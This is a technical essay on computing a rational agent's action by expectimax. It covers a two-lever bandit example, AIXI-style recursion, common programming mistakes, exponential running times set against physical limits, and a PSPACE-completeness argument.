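For each action, the agent averages the values of the histories that might come next, weighted by their probabilities. The rational action is the one with the largest average, and $V$ is that average. If several actions tie, the agent can choose any of them (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of AIXI*). They all have the same value, so the choice doesn't affect any earlier step.

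Hutter writes the recursion for an agent whose utility $U$ is the sum of its rewards. The value after the last cycle is zero, and each earlier cycle adds its own reward to the value of what follows. Hutter's value therefore includes only future rewards, while $V$ here also includes the rewards the agent has already collected. Those past rewards are the same for every action the agent is considering, so both versions choose the same action.

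### Two levers

Suppose an agent has two pulls and can choose lever L or lever R for each. L pays 1 with probability 0.6 on every pull. R either always pays 1 or never pays, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Utility is the total payoff.

In Omohundro's timing, this problem has $N=3$. The first sensation, $S_1$, is blank. The agent then pulls a lever and receives the first payoff as $S_2$, then pulls again and receives the second payoff as $S_3$. The third action comes too late to affect either payoff.

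The agent starts with the second pull. There are four histories it might have by then, and for each one it works out the expected total for either lever:

| First pull | Payoff | Probability of that payoff | Expected total if L is next | Expected total if R is next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| L | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| R | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 |
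| R | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the third row, R has just paid, so it must be the kind that always pays. Pulling it again gives a total of 2, while switching to L gives an average total of 1.6. In the fourth row, R has failed, so it will never pay and the agent should switch to L. After a first pull of L, the agent knows no more about R than it did at the start, and L is still better.

Now the agent can choose its first pull:

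- L first: $0.6 \times 1.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 1.2$.
- R first: $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$.

The rational action is R, even though R is the worse lever for any single pull.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

The best behaviour can also be defined without recursion. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) list the possible policies, calculate the expected reward of each, and choose the policy with the highest.

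For the two levers, the agent compares eight plans. Each plan specifies which lever to pull first, which to pull second if the first pull pays, and which to pull second if it doesn't.

| Second pull | L first | R first |
|---|---|---|
| L either way | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| R either way | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| L if the first pull paid, R if not | 1.16 | 0.8 |
| R if the first pull paid, L if not | 1.14 | 1.3 |

The best plan is worth 1.3, which matches the recursion. This is no coincidence. A policy can respond to each sensation separately, so the best policy uses the best response to each. If $g(s,a)$ is what action $a$ contributes to the expected utility after sensation $s$, and $f$ is a rule that names an action for each sensation, then

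$$\max_{f}\sum_s g(s,f(s))=\sum_s\max_a g(s,a)$$

The left side is a search over rules, and the right side is a search over actions, one sensation at a time. Hutter uses this exchange to prove that the two definitions agree for a two-step problem, and says the general proof works the same way with messier notation.

The two definitions can still differ on histories that the best policy never reaches. If the agent plans to start with R, its plan is worth 1.3 whatever it would have done after L. Leike and Hutter therefore call a policy optimal only if it achieves the highest possible value after every history. Omohundro's formula also covers every history, so if somebody accidentally pulls L first, the formula still gives the right second pull, which is L.

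### The nested form

Substituting the recursion into itself produces a single long expression in which each probability multiplies a maximum over later actions. The probability can move inside that maximum because it is never negative, so multiplying every option by it doesn't change which option is best. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of agents of this kind, similarly uses the fact that adding the same reward to every option raises the maximum by that amount.

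Once all the probabilities are on the inside, they multiply together. The probability of $S_{t+1}$ given the history, times the probability of $S_{t+2}$ given the longer history, and so on up to $S_N$, equals the probability of the whole remaining sequence. The rational action is then

$$A^R_t=\operatorname*{argmax}_{A_t}\sum_{S_{t+1}}\max_{A_{t+1}}\sum_{S_{t+2}}\cdots\max_{A_{N-1}}\sum_{S_N}U(S_{1:N})\,P(S_{1:N}\mid A_{1:N-1})$$

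This calculation uses the probability of the complete sequence, as Omohundro's formula does. Hutter's version uses the probability of the future given the past and replaces $U$ with the sum of future rewards, but it maximises and sums in the same pattern. Computer scientists call this calculation expectimax. It resembles the minimax method for chess, except that it averages over the world's possible responses instead of assuming that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program.

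The order of the operations represents what the agent knows when it acts. An action may depend on the sensations to its left in the expression, but not on those to its right. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* stresses that averaging and maximising must follow chronological order.

The two-lever problem shows why the order of the maximisations and sums matters. Moving both maximisations to the front forces the agent to choose its second pull before it sees the first payoff, and the best it can then expect is 1.2. Moving the last maximisation inside the last sum lets the agent choose its second pull as if it already knew the second payoff. The calculation then gives 1.5 for starting with R, which no real policy can achieve.

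### Why the past probability can stay in

The recursion for $V$ uses probabilities conditional on the history, while the nested form uses joint probabilities, which cover the past as well. To see why the two lead to the same choices, define

$$W(S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1})=P(S_{1:t}\mid A_{1:t-1})\;V(S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1})$$

Multiplying the recursion for $V$ by the probability of the past gives

$$W(S_{1:t},A_{1:t-1})=\max_{A_t}\sum_{S_{t+1}}W(S_{1:t+1},A_{1:t})$$

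The agent no longer needs conditional probabilities, only the probability of each complete sequence, which enters at the last step, where $W=U\times P$. As before, the probability of the past only scales every candidate's score by the same factor.

For example, suppose the agent has pulled R and received 1. If it pulls L next, the payoffs 1 and 1 have a joint probability of 0.3, and the payoffs 1 and 0 have a joint probability of 0.2, so L scores $0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.8$. If it pulls R again, the payoffs 1 and 1 have a joint probability of 0.5 and no other sequence that starts with 1 is possible, so R scores $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Dividing both scores by 0.5, the probability of receiving 1 from the first pull of R, gives the 1.6 and 2 in the first table, so R scores higher than L in both versions.

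The argument fails after a history that the prior ruled out. Suppose R pays once and then doesn't pay, and the agent has a third pull. Under the agent's prior this is impossible, so the conditional probability of the next payoff is zero divided by zero. If the agent uses joint probabilities instead, every action scores zero, so it has no reason to prefer either lever. The prior should have given some probability to a lever that pays only sometimes.

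The probabilities also have to add up to one. Leike and Hutter give an example in which they don't, because the world may stop sending sensations. One action earns a reward of 1, after which the world ends. The other earns a tiny reward, and the world continues forever with no further reward. The first action is better, but the nested form counts only runs that continue, so it gives the first action a value of zero and picks the second. A recursion that credits each reward when it arrives picks the first action.

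This problem affects AIXI, because its prior includes programs that stop producing output. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the recursive value to utility functions other than sums of rewards. If the utility is a sum of rewards, the agent keeps the rewards it had collected when the run ended. In Omohundro's finite setting, a simpler solution is to add a sensation that means "nothing more happens", give it the missing probability, and have $U$ score the runs that contain it.

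### A short program

The recursion for $W$ is also the simplest one to program:

```
function W(sensations, actions):
    if there are N sensations:
        return U(sensations) * P(sensations | actions)
    return the largest score(sensations, actions, a) over all actions a

function score(sensations, actions, a):
    return the sum of W(sensations + s, actions + a) over all sensations s

function rational_action(sensations, actions):
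    if there are N sensations:
        return any action
    return the action a with the largest score(sensations, actions, a)
```

`sensations + s` means the list of sensations with $s$ added at the end. `W` and `score` call each other until they reach a complete run, then return their results through the earlier calls.

The calls form a tree with two kinds of branching point. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) call them decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the world supplies a sensation. In the two-lever problem, the program starts with a blank sensation and an empty list of actions, evaluates 16 complete runs, and returns R. The number of runs grows exponentially with the horizon.

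If the prior is a mixture of hypotheses, the program can store the probability of the history under each hypothesis and multiply it by the probability of the latest sensation, instead of calculating $P$ from scratch for every run. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that the work per step is then proportional to the number of hypotheses.

The agent can run the program once and store its answers for every history, or run it again after each sensation. As long as $U$, $P$ and $N$ stay the same, both methods give the same behaviour, except possibly when actions tie, because when the agent works out at step 1 what it would do after R fails, it solves the same problem it will face if R does fail.

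Sunehag and Hutter make a requirement of this kind one of their basic principles. In their setting, an agent picks a program to predict a sequence. If the next observation matches the program's output and the rewards stay the same, the agent must not change its pick. They derive the rule for updating probabilities from this principle, rather than assuming the rule.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that a horizon that moves forward with the agent can break this agreement. Suppose a savings pot grows by 1 at every step and the agent can empty it once. An agent that always plans two actions ahead will decide to wait now and empty the pot at the next step. When that step comes, it makes the same plan again, so it never empties the pot.

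### What the agent gains by learning

Omohundro says that the formula includes Bayesian inference, search and deliberation. All three appear in the two-lever calculation, although none of them has its own line in the program.

As with the single lever machine, the inference is contained in the joint probabilities, because they already imply that R is certain to pay again once it has paid. The search consists of comparing the levers at each decision node. Deliberation presumably means working out what the agent would do after each possible payoff and using the answers to choose the first pull.

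The calculation also gives information a value. Pulling R first gives the agent 0.1 less on average than pulling L, because R has an expected payoff of 0.5 and L has one of 0.6. But the agent can use the result to choose its next lever. This raises the expected payoff of the second pull from 0.6 to 0.8, because the agent now gets 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The information is therefore worth 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 lost on the first pull.

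The agent explores without a bonus for curiosity, but only when it expects to use what it learns. It learns nothing useful from pulling L, because it already knows L's odds. If the good kind of R paid only 55% of the time, learning about R would be useless too, since no result could make R a better choice than L.

Whether the agent tries R first depends on how often L pays. If L pays with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least a half, starting with L is worth $2p$ and starting with R is worth $1+0.5p$, so R is the better first pull when $p$ is below two thirds. At $p=0.7$, starting with L is worth 1.4 and starting with R is worth 1.35, so the agent pulls L both times and never finds out which kind of lever R is. With more pulls left, it would accept a larger initial loss to find out, because it could use what it learned more often.

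The agent might also buy the information. Suppose an honest bystander knows whether R pays and offers to tell the agent before its first pull. If R pays, the agent will collect 2. If R doesn't, it will pull L twice and collect 1.2 on average. The tip raises the value of the problem from 1.3 to 1.6, so the agent should pay up to 0.3 for it. An agent that couldn't experiment would otherwise pull L twice, so it should pay up to 0.4.

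Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent like this, because the agent could always ignore it. This assumes that nothing else changes. A poker player may do worse if the other players know he has seen their cards. But the result of a particular experiment can leave the agent worse off. Starting with R gives it a 20% chance of ending with nothing, compared with 16% if it pulls L twice.

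If the designer cares mainly about avoiding that outcome, $U$ could be 1 if at least one pull pays and 0 otherwise. Starting with R is now worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$, and pulling L twice is worth $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$. The prior hasn't changed, but the rational first pull is now L. Information is less useful to the agent here because it has nothing left to gain after one payoff.

### Misreading the formula

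The formula is so compact that it is easy to program incorrectly. The most tempting mistake is to treat $A^R_{t+1:N}$ as a fixed list of actions. In the two-lever example, the best fixed list is L then L, worth 1.2, so an agent programmed this way pulls L first.

Making a new list after every sensation would not fix this. After the first pull of L, the agent has one pull left and still thinks R has a 50% chance of paying, so it pulls L again. The agent would use any evidence about R that it happened to get, but it never chooses an action in order to get that evidence.

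Another mistake is to look only one step ahead. L has the higher expected payoff on the next pull, so an agent that makes this mistake also pulls L twice and expects 1.2. Hutter finds the same failure in function minimisation, where a system tries inputs to a function to find low outputs. A system that aims for the lowest expected output on every try does badly, because it also learns about the function from its tries.

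The two mistakes happen to give the same answer here, but they are different. Suppose a third lever is known to yield nothing on the first pull and 3 on the second. An agent that compares fixed lists of actions will find the plan of pulling it twice, because that plan doesn't depend on what the agent observes. An agent that looks only one step ahead will pull L on the first turn and lose the chance to pull the third lever twice.

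A program can also do the maximisations and sums in the right order but use the wrong probabilities. Veness and colleagues warn in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* that the history has to grow during the search, so that the agent's imagined future self has the evidence it would really have. If a programmer uses today's probabilities throughout, the program will give R a 50% chance of paying on the second pull, even in the branch where R has just paid. Starting with R then appears to be worth $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$, and the agent chooses L. This error is hard to notice in testing, because the agent still updates correctly on the payoffs it actually receives.

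In Omohundro's 2013 post, the argmax runs over $A_t$, but the probability contains $A^R_t$. Read literally, the sum doesn't depend on the action the agent is choosing, so every action ties. Omohundro's slides use $A^R_t$ both under the argmax and in the probability, so the same symbol stands for the candidate action and the chosen one. In both cases, the sensible reading is to try each possible action in place of $A^R_t$ in the probability and keep the one that gives the largest sum.

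Even a correct program relies on the agent's later choices being rational. Suppose a fault in the machine makes every second pull operate L, whichever lever the agent chooses. The agent can no longer benefit from learning that R pays, so starting with R is worth only 1.1, and L is the better first pull. An agent that doesn't know about the fault will still calculate 1.3 and start with R. The designer can include this fault in $P$, as a fact about what happens when the agent chooses R on its second turn. It is less clear what to do when the fault is in the agent's own reasoning, or when its actions can alter that reasoning. Omohundro acknowledges that defining the model involves "subtleties" when a system can sense and modify its own structure.

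## Counting the steps of the exact computation

Omohundro's figure of $O(N S^N A^N)$ steps is the number of complete histories a program has to score, multiplied by the steps needed to score each one. Each of the $N$ sensations has $S$ possibilities and each of the $N$ actions has $A$, so there are $S^N A^N$ complete histories. To score one, the program multiplies $N$ probabilities, one for each sensation given what came before it, and adds up $N$ rewards. That takes about $2N$ operations, or $O(N)$.

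This count is slightly too high, because the agent has already received $S_1$ when it first chooses, and $A_N$ comes too late to matter. The program only needs to score $(SA)^{N-1}$ runs. For the two levers, with two payoffs and $N=3$, that is the 16 runs mentioned earlier. With two sensations, two actions and $N=11$, it is $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$. At step $t$, $(SA)^{N-t}$ runs remain, so the number falls by a factor of $SA$ at every step.

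### Sharing common beginnings

Two runs that differ only in their last sensation share all but one of their probabilities, so a better program carries the product and the total reward so far down the tree, and does a fixed amount of work at each branching point. The number of decision nodes, counting the complete runs at the ends of the branches, is

$$1+SA+(SA)^2+\cdots+(SA)^{N-1}=\frac{(SA)^N-1}{SA-1}$$

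With $SA=4$ and $N=11$ this comes to 1,398,101, only a third more than the number of complete runs, because the count no longer includes the factor $N$. Veness and colleagues accordingly give the time needed to look $m$ steps ahead as $O((SA)^m)$, and call it "unacceptable for all but tiny values of $m$".

The same series gives the total number of steps if the program runs again after every sensation. Each search takes $1/SA$ as many steps as the one before, so most of the computation goes into choosing the first action. Choosing all the actions takes a third more steps than choosing the first one alone if $SA=4$, and about 1% more if $SA=100$.

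All of this assumes that $U$ and $P$ are quick to update. A sum of rewards is quick to update, and so is the coffee robot's utility function, which depends only on the number of deliveries so far. If updating the utility requires rereading the whole run, the factor $N$ returns. It isn't enough for $U$ and $P$ to be computable, since a computable function can take arbitrarily long to evaluate.

### Listing every policy

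The alternative is to list the policies and evaluate each one. After the first sensation, a plan has to name one action for step 1, one for each of the $S$ sensations that might come next, one for each of the $S^2$ pairs after that, and so on up to step $N-1$. That makes $(S^{N-1}-1)/(S-1)$ situations with $A$ choices in each, so the number of plans is

$$A^{(S^{N-1}-1)/(S-1)}$$

The two levers have three situations and therefore eight plans, the ones compared earlier.

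Strictly, a policy also specifies actions for histories that it would never produce. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011), a paper on planning for teams of agents, explains why the count can leave these histories out. A policy without randomness fixes its own past actions, so the sensations alone determine which history it has reached, and policies that differ only on unreached histories behave identically. With two levers, there are 32 policies in the strict sense, but they form eight groups of four, and the policies within each group behave identically.

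Kaelbling et al. (1998) describe how such plans fit together. A plan with $k$ decisions consists of a first action and, for each sensation that might follow, a plan with $k-1$ decisions. The number of plans at each stage is therefore $A$ times the previous number raised to the power $S$. With two sensations and two actions, it grows like this:

| Decisions left | Complete runs | Plans |
|---|---|---|
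| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 |
| 4 | 256 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 2,147,483,648 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | $2^{1023}$, or about $9\times 10^{307}$ |

The number of runs grows exponentially with the horizon, while the number of plans grows doubly exponentially, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. Evaluating a single plan in the last row also requires averaging over 1,024 sequences of sensations.

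The recursion avoids this because, as shown earlier, the agent can choose its best response to each sensation separately. Suppose five decisions are left and the agent is considering one first action. Two sensations could follow, each with 32,768 possible plans for what to do next. A list of complete plans would include every pairing of a plan for one sensation with a plan for the other, about a billion in all. The recursion instead finds the best plan for each sensation separately, and it saves work in the same way while finding each of those plans.

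This only works if whoever acts next knows everything that has been sensed so far. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) studies teams whose members share a goal but can't tell each other what they sense. One member's best action then depends on what a partner would do after each thing the partner might have seen, so the best action in one branch can't be chosen without considering other branches. Exact methods at the time could handle only tiny cases, with two agents and a horizon below four. The paper treats a policy as a selection from a list of sequences of actions and sensations, which grows only exponentially. Its method solved a standard puzzle with a horizon of four in 72 seconds, while an earlier method needed hours.

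### Running times

Even a single exponential is feasible only for short horizons. The table below assumes ten sensations, ten actions and a machine that does $10^{18}$ operations a second. LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that leads the latest ranking of supercomputers, does $2.198\times10^{18}$ calculations a second, a little over twice as many (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). The last column uses the lower count, $(SA)^{N-1}$, and ignores constant factors.

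| $N$ | Steps, $N S^N A^N$ | Time | Time for $(SA)^{N-1}$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5\times10^{10}$ | 50 nanoseconds | 0.1 nanoseconds |
| 8 | $8\times10^{16}$ | 0.08 seconds | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 10 | $10^{21}$ | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 12 | $1.2\times10^{25}$ | 139 days | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | $1.5\times10^{31}$ | 475,000 years | 317 years |
| 20 | $2\times10^{41}$ | $6\times10^{15}$ years | $3\times10^{12}$ years |
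| 60 | $6\times10^{121}$ | $2\times10^{96}$ years | $3\times10^{92}$ years |

The more careful program is at least a thousand times faster from $N=10$ onwards, but this lets the agent look only one or two steps further ahead.

Ten sensations is also very few. A black-and-white image of eight by eight pixels has $2^{64}$ possible values, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. With such images as sensations and only two actions, the lower count gives 37 seconds on this machine for a horizon of 2 and 43 trillion years for a horizon of 3. The work depends on the total amount of information in the future sensations and actions, and it doubles with every additional bit.

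### What a faster machine buys

Turning the formula round gives the horizon that an agent can afford. If it has time for $C$ operations, then, ignoring the factor $N$,

$$N\approx\frac{\log C}{\log(SA)}$$

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of computing power. With ten sensations and ten actions, a machine has to be about a hundred times faster to handle one more step. If speeds doubled every two years, the horizon would grow by one step about every 13 years. On a second benchmark, which depends more heavily on moving data around, Xinhua gives LineShine's speed as only $2.2\times10^{16}$ calculations a second. This hundredfold drop shortens the agent's horizon by one step.

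Physics limits how far this can go, because the maximum number of elementary operations a system can do per second is proportional to its energy. In Edge's *The Computational Universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd describes applying this limit to the visible universe. He starts from an observed density of about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre and an age of about 13 billion years, which give the total energy. Dividing that energy by Planck's constant gives the maximum number of operations per second, and multiplying by the age gives the maximum total since the Big Bang.

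*Computational Capacity of the Universe* (Lloyd, 2002) estimates that the universe could have performed about $10^{120}$ elementary operations, or about $10^{123}$ with the constant factors that the rougher estimate leaves out. Omohundro uses $10^{122}$ in his slides. The choice of estimate changes the longest computable horizon only slightly. For an agent with ten sensations and ten actions, Omohundro's count gives a horizon of 59 on the lowest estimate and 60 on the other two. The real limit would be lower, because multiplying two numbers takes many of Lloyd's elementary operations.

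Splitting the work between processors doesn't avoid the limit. Lloyd points out that dividing a fixed amount of energy among more logic gates slows each gate in proportion, so the total number of operations per second stays the same.

Lloyd also made a deliberately high estimate that human-made computers had done no more than about $2\times10^{31}$ elementary operations in total by 2002. The exact computation for a horizon of 15 would require most of that total.

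Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can’t Search 500 Bits*, also cites Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer running at the physical limit of $10^{51}$ operations a second. The machine in the table can handle a horizon of 8 steps within a second. The ultimate laptop is $10^{33}$ times faster but could handle only 24 steps in the same time.

Listing every policy reaches the limit at a much shorter horizon. Omohundro notes that $10^{122}$ is roughly $2^{406}$. An agent with only two sensations and two actions has $2^{511}$ policies at a horizon of 10, more than the visible universe could have gone through one by one. An ordinary computer doing a billion operations a second could run the recursion for the same agent in about a millisecond.

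### Shannon's estimate for chess

Claude Shannon made a similar calculation long before Omohundro. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he considers a machine that plays perfectly by working backwards from the end of every possible game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about $10^3$ possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which gives about $10^{120}$ variations. This is $(SA)^N$ with $A$ and $S$ both about 30 and $N=40$. Minimax and expectimax go through the same number of variations.

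Shannon adds that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to calculate its first move. This greatly understates the time, since $10^{120}$ microseconds is about $3\times10^{106}$ years. The estimate of 40 moves is also low, because players usually resign before checkmate, while the machine would have to calculate to the end of the game.

In the lecture slides *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, Hsu (2025) estimates that modern hardware is about $10^8$ times faster than Shannon's imaginary machine but "still not fast enough". Each pair of moves multiplies the number of variations by a thousand, so a machine $10^8$ times faster can search fewer than three more pairs in the same time.

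### Time and memory

The calculation needs very little memory if $U$ and $P$ are easy to evaluate. The program can work depth-first, following one run to its end before backing up and trying the next. It only has to store the current run and four numbers for each step: the product of probabilities so far, the total reward so far, the sum over the sensations already tried, and the best score among the actions already tried. When it finishes a branch, it keeps only the score.

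At $N=60$ that comes to a few hundred numbers. The numbers get longer, because multiplying sixty probabilities with two decimal places each can produce 120 decimal places. They would still fit easily in any computer's memory, even though the computation would take too long to ever finish.

The drawback is that the program also discards its decisions. By the time it picks $A_1$, it has computed the best action after every possible $S_2$, but it has to search again at the next step, which adds the small amount of extra computation given above. Storing the best plan would take one action for each of about $10^{13}$ situations when $S=10$ and $N=15$. This would fit on a few large disks, but it wouldn't shorten the original search.

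Shannon considered a similar "dictionary" for chess that lists the right move for every position. He estimated that it would need about $10^{43}$ entries and also ruled it out. It is far smaller than Russell and Norvig's table of $35^{100}$ entries because many different games lead to the same position.

### Tables and short descriptions

The computation needs far more memory if the designer supplies $U$ and $P$ as tables. A table for $U$ has $S^N$ entries. A table for $P$ needs a probability for each sequence of sensations under each sequence of the first $N-1$ actions, so it has $S^N A^{N-1}$ entries. With ten sensations, ten actions and a horizon of 10, the table for $P$ has $10^{19}$ entries. At a horizon of 46 it has $10^{91}$, more than the $10^{90}$ bits that Lloyd estimates all the matter in the visible universe could store.

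Computer scientists usually measure an algorithm's running time against the length of its input. Expectimax on full tables is fast by that measure. It looks up each relevant entry about once, so its running time is roughly proportional to the size of the tables. That time is still exponential in $N$, as is the time needed just to read the tables.

Designers rarely write tables like this. They can describe the lever machines with two rewards and a few probabilities, and the description stays the same length whether the agent has three pulls or three hundred. When the description is this short, the exponential time comes from the calculation itself.

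Describing the world through its possible states can cause the same trouble. Boutilier and Poole's *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes* points out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so even specifying a problem state by state is difficult. A house with 30 lights that can each be on or off has over a billion states, but if each light depends only on its own switch, 30 short rules can describe the house.

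Some utility functions have no short description. Suppose there are two sensations and a horizon of 20, and $U$ gives each sequence either 0 or 1. There are 1,048,576 sequences and therefore $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ such functions. There are far fewer short descriptions, so most of these functions take about a million bits to write down in any language the designer uses.

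## Whether a better algorithm could avoid exponential time

Slow methods often have faster alternatives. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time takes about a billion steps, while the formula $n(n+1)/2$ takes three. Omohundro's figure doesn't settle whether the agent's calculation has a similar shortcut. That depends on how much information the program can get about $U$ and $P$.

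### A lock with one right code

Suppose the agent faces a lock with six dials, each numbered 0 to 9. The agent sets one dial at each step and senses nothing useful until it has set the last one, when the lock either opens or stays shut. Utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. Exactly one of the million codes works.

Now suppose the program that computes the agent's action has to treat $P$ as a black box. It can only submit a code and get back the probability that the lock opens, which is 1 for the right code and 0 for every other. Each wrong code rules out only itself. In the worst case, the program has to rule out 999,999 codes before it knows all six digits, and 900,000 before it knows even the first. Trying codes in a random order doesn't help much, because after trying half of them, the program has only about an even chance of having found the right one. With $M$ dials and $A$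 positions on each, there are $A^M$ codes, so the work grows exponentially with $M$ whatever method the program uses.

The agent's prior already gives probability 1 to this lock opening after the right code, so the only difficulty is computing which code that is. If the prior were instead spread evenly over the million codes, the calculation would be trivial, because every code would have the same chance of working and any choice would be rational.

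Sensations make the search longer. Suppose random sensations arrive between the actions, and the agent wins only after one particular history of actions and sensations. There are $S^{N-2}A^{N-1}$ histories to check before the final sensation, while the recursion goes through $(SA)^{N-1}$ runs, which is $S$ times as many. For black boxes, no exact method can be much more than $S$ times faster than the recursion. But even a rational agent wins with a probability of only $1/S^{N-2}$, so the choice of actions makes very little difference to expected utility in this example.

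On a quantum computer, Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm would find the original lock's six-digit code with about 785 evaluations of $P$. In general, the number of evaluations it needs is roughly the square root of the number of codes, and Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The square root halves the exponent, so a quantum computer could open a lock with twice as many dials in about as many evaluations as a classical computer needs for the original. The number of evaluations would still grow exponentially with the number of dials.

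In practice $P$ is rarely a black box, because the designer wrote it down. If its definition contains the line "the lock opens if the code is 314159", a program that reads the definition can find the code immediately. But if the definition instead applies a cryptographic function to the agent's code and compares the result with a stored number, there may be no better method than trying codes.

### P, NP and PSPACE

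For methods that can read the problem's description, complexity theorists measure the work relative to the description's length. They mostly study yes-or-no questions. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues turn a planning problem into such a question by asking whether any policy has an expected reward at or above a given threshold. A program that computes the best expected reward can answer this question, and a program that answers it for any threshold can close in on the best reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

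Four classes of problems matter here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the description.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check.
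- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

Each class contains the ones before it. A program can use only polynomially much memory in polynomially many steps, and a program that tries every proposed solution to an NP problem can reuse the same memory each time. A program with $m$ bits of memory has about $2^m$ configurations, so it either finishes within roughly that many steps or repeats itself forever. Theorists have proved that P and EXP differ, so at least one of these classes is strictly larger than the one before it.

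A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE has a fast translation into it. It is PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE. A polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-hard problem would give one for every problem in PSPACE, which includes every problem in NP.

### A game against coin flips

Christos Papadimitriou's *Games against nature* (1985) studies games in which the opponent moves at random. It shows that several natural problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete. One of them is stochastic satisfiability, which starts from a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The player sets $x_1$, a fair coin sets $x_2$, the player sees the result and sets $x_3$, and so on. The problem is to decide whether the player can make the formula true with probability at least one half.

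Littman (1999), in *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability*, defines the value of such a game by taking a maximum at each of the player's turns and an average at each coin. This is expectimax, so the game translates directly into a problem for Omohundro's agent:

1. At each step, the agent's action sets the next variable that belongs to it.
2. The next sensation reports that action together with the result of a fair coin, which sets the variable after it. There are therefore four possible sensations.
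3. Once every variable has a value, $U$ is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

Omohundro's $U$ takes only sensations as input, so the sensations have to repeat the agent's actions. With $k$ coins, every run that reports the actions correctly has probability $2^{-k}$, and every other run has probability zero. This prior could hardly be simpler, and the agent has nothing to learn about its world.

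Take a formula that is true only if all four of these clauses are true:

- $x_1$ or $x_2$
- $x_2$ or $x_3$
- not $x_2$, or not $x_3$
- not $x_1$, or $x_3$, or $x_4$

The agent sets $x_1$ and $x_3$. Suppose it makes $x_1$ true. If the coin then makes $x_2$ false, the agent can satisfy the whole formula by making $x_3$ true. If the coin makes $x_2$ true, $x_3$ has to be false, and the last clause depends on the final coin. Making $x_1$ true therefore succeeds with probability $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. If the agent makes $x_1$ false instead, it succeeds only when $x_2$ comes up true, which happens half the time. The rational first action is to make $x_1$ true.

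This formula has only 16 possible settings. One with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses would fit on a few pages but have $2^{300}$ settings, or about $2\times10^{90}$. If a program could compute the rational action for every formula in polynomial time, it could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

The program wouldn't have to report the action's expected utility, because the answer to the yes-or-no question can be read from the agent's first action. A designer could add a step at the start where the agent either plays the game or accepts a sure utility of $\tfrac12-2^{-k-1}$. The best chance of success is always a multiple of $2^{-k}$, so the two options never tie, and the agent plays exactly when it can succeed at least half the time.

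The problem is also no harder than PSPACE, because the depth-first calculation needs only polynomial memory if computing $U$ and $P$ does too and the horizon is at most polynomial in the length of the description. The yes-or-no version of computing the rational action from short programs for $U$ and $P$ is therefore PSPACE-complete.

If an opponent, rather than coin flips, set those variables and tried to make the formula false, deciding whether the agent could always win would also be PSPACE-complete. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, concludes that for games of this type, playing against nature is just as hard as playing against an evenly matched opponent.

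The argument so far concerns the worst formulas. On others, a program can often do better by skipping parts of the tree, and Littman's program has several rules for this. If one of the agent's variables appears alone in a clause, the agent has to set it to make the clause true, so the program tries only that setting. If one setting of a variable already reaches the threshold, the program doesn't need to try the other. It can skip fewer branches at coin flips, because both outcomes usually contribute to the average.

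Littman tested the program on 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables. Formulas in which coins set every variable took the most work at their peak, even though theory places that problem in a lower complexity class than the game with alternating turns. Each time Littman replaced a coin with a choice, the work seemed to fall by a constant fraction. Savings like these can make larger problems practical, but the running time still grows exponentially, with a smaller base.

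### Worlds with hidden states

In the coin game, the difficulty comes from a utility function that depends on all the variables together. Most designers would rather describe a manageable list of world states and add up rewards. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the current world state, and the next state depends only on that state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only sensations that depend on the state. All the probabilities and rewards can be listed in tables that a computer can read quickly.

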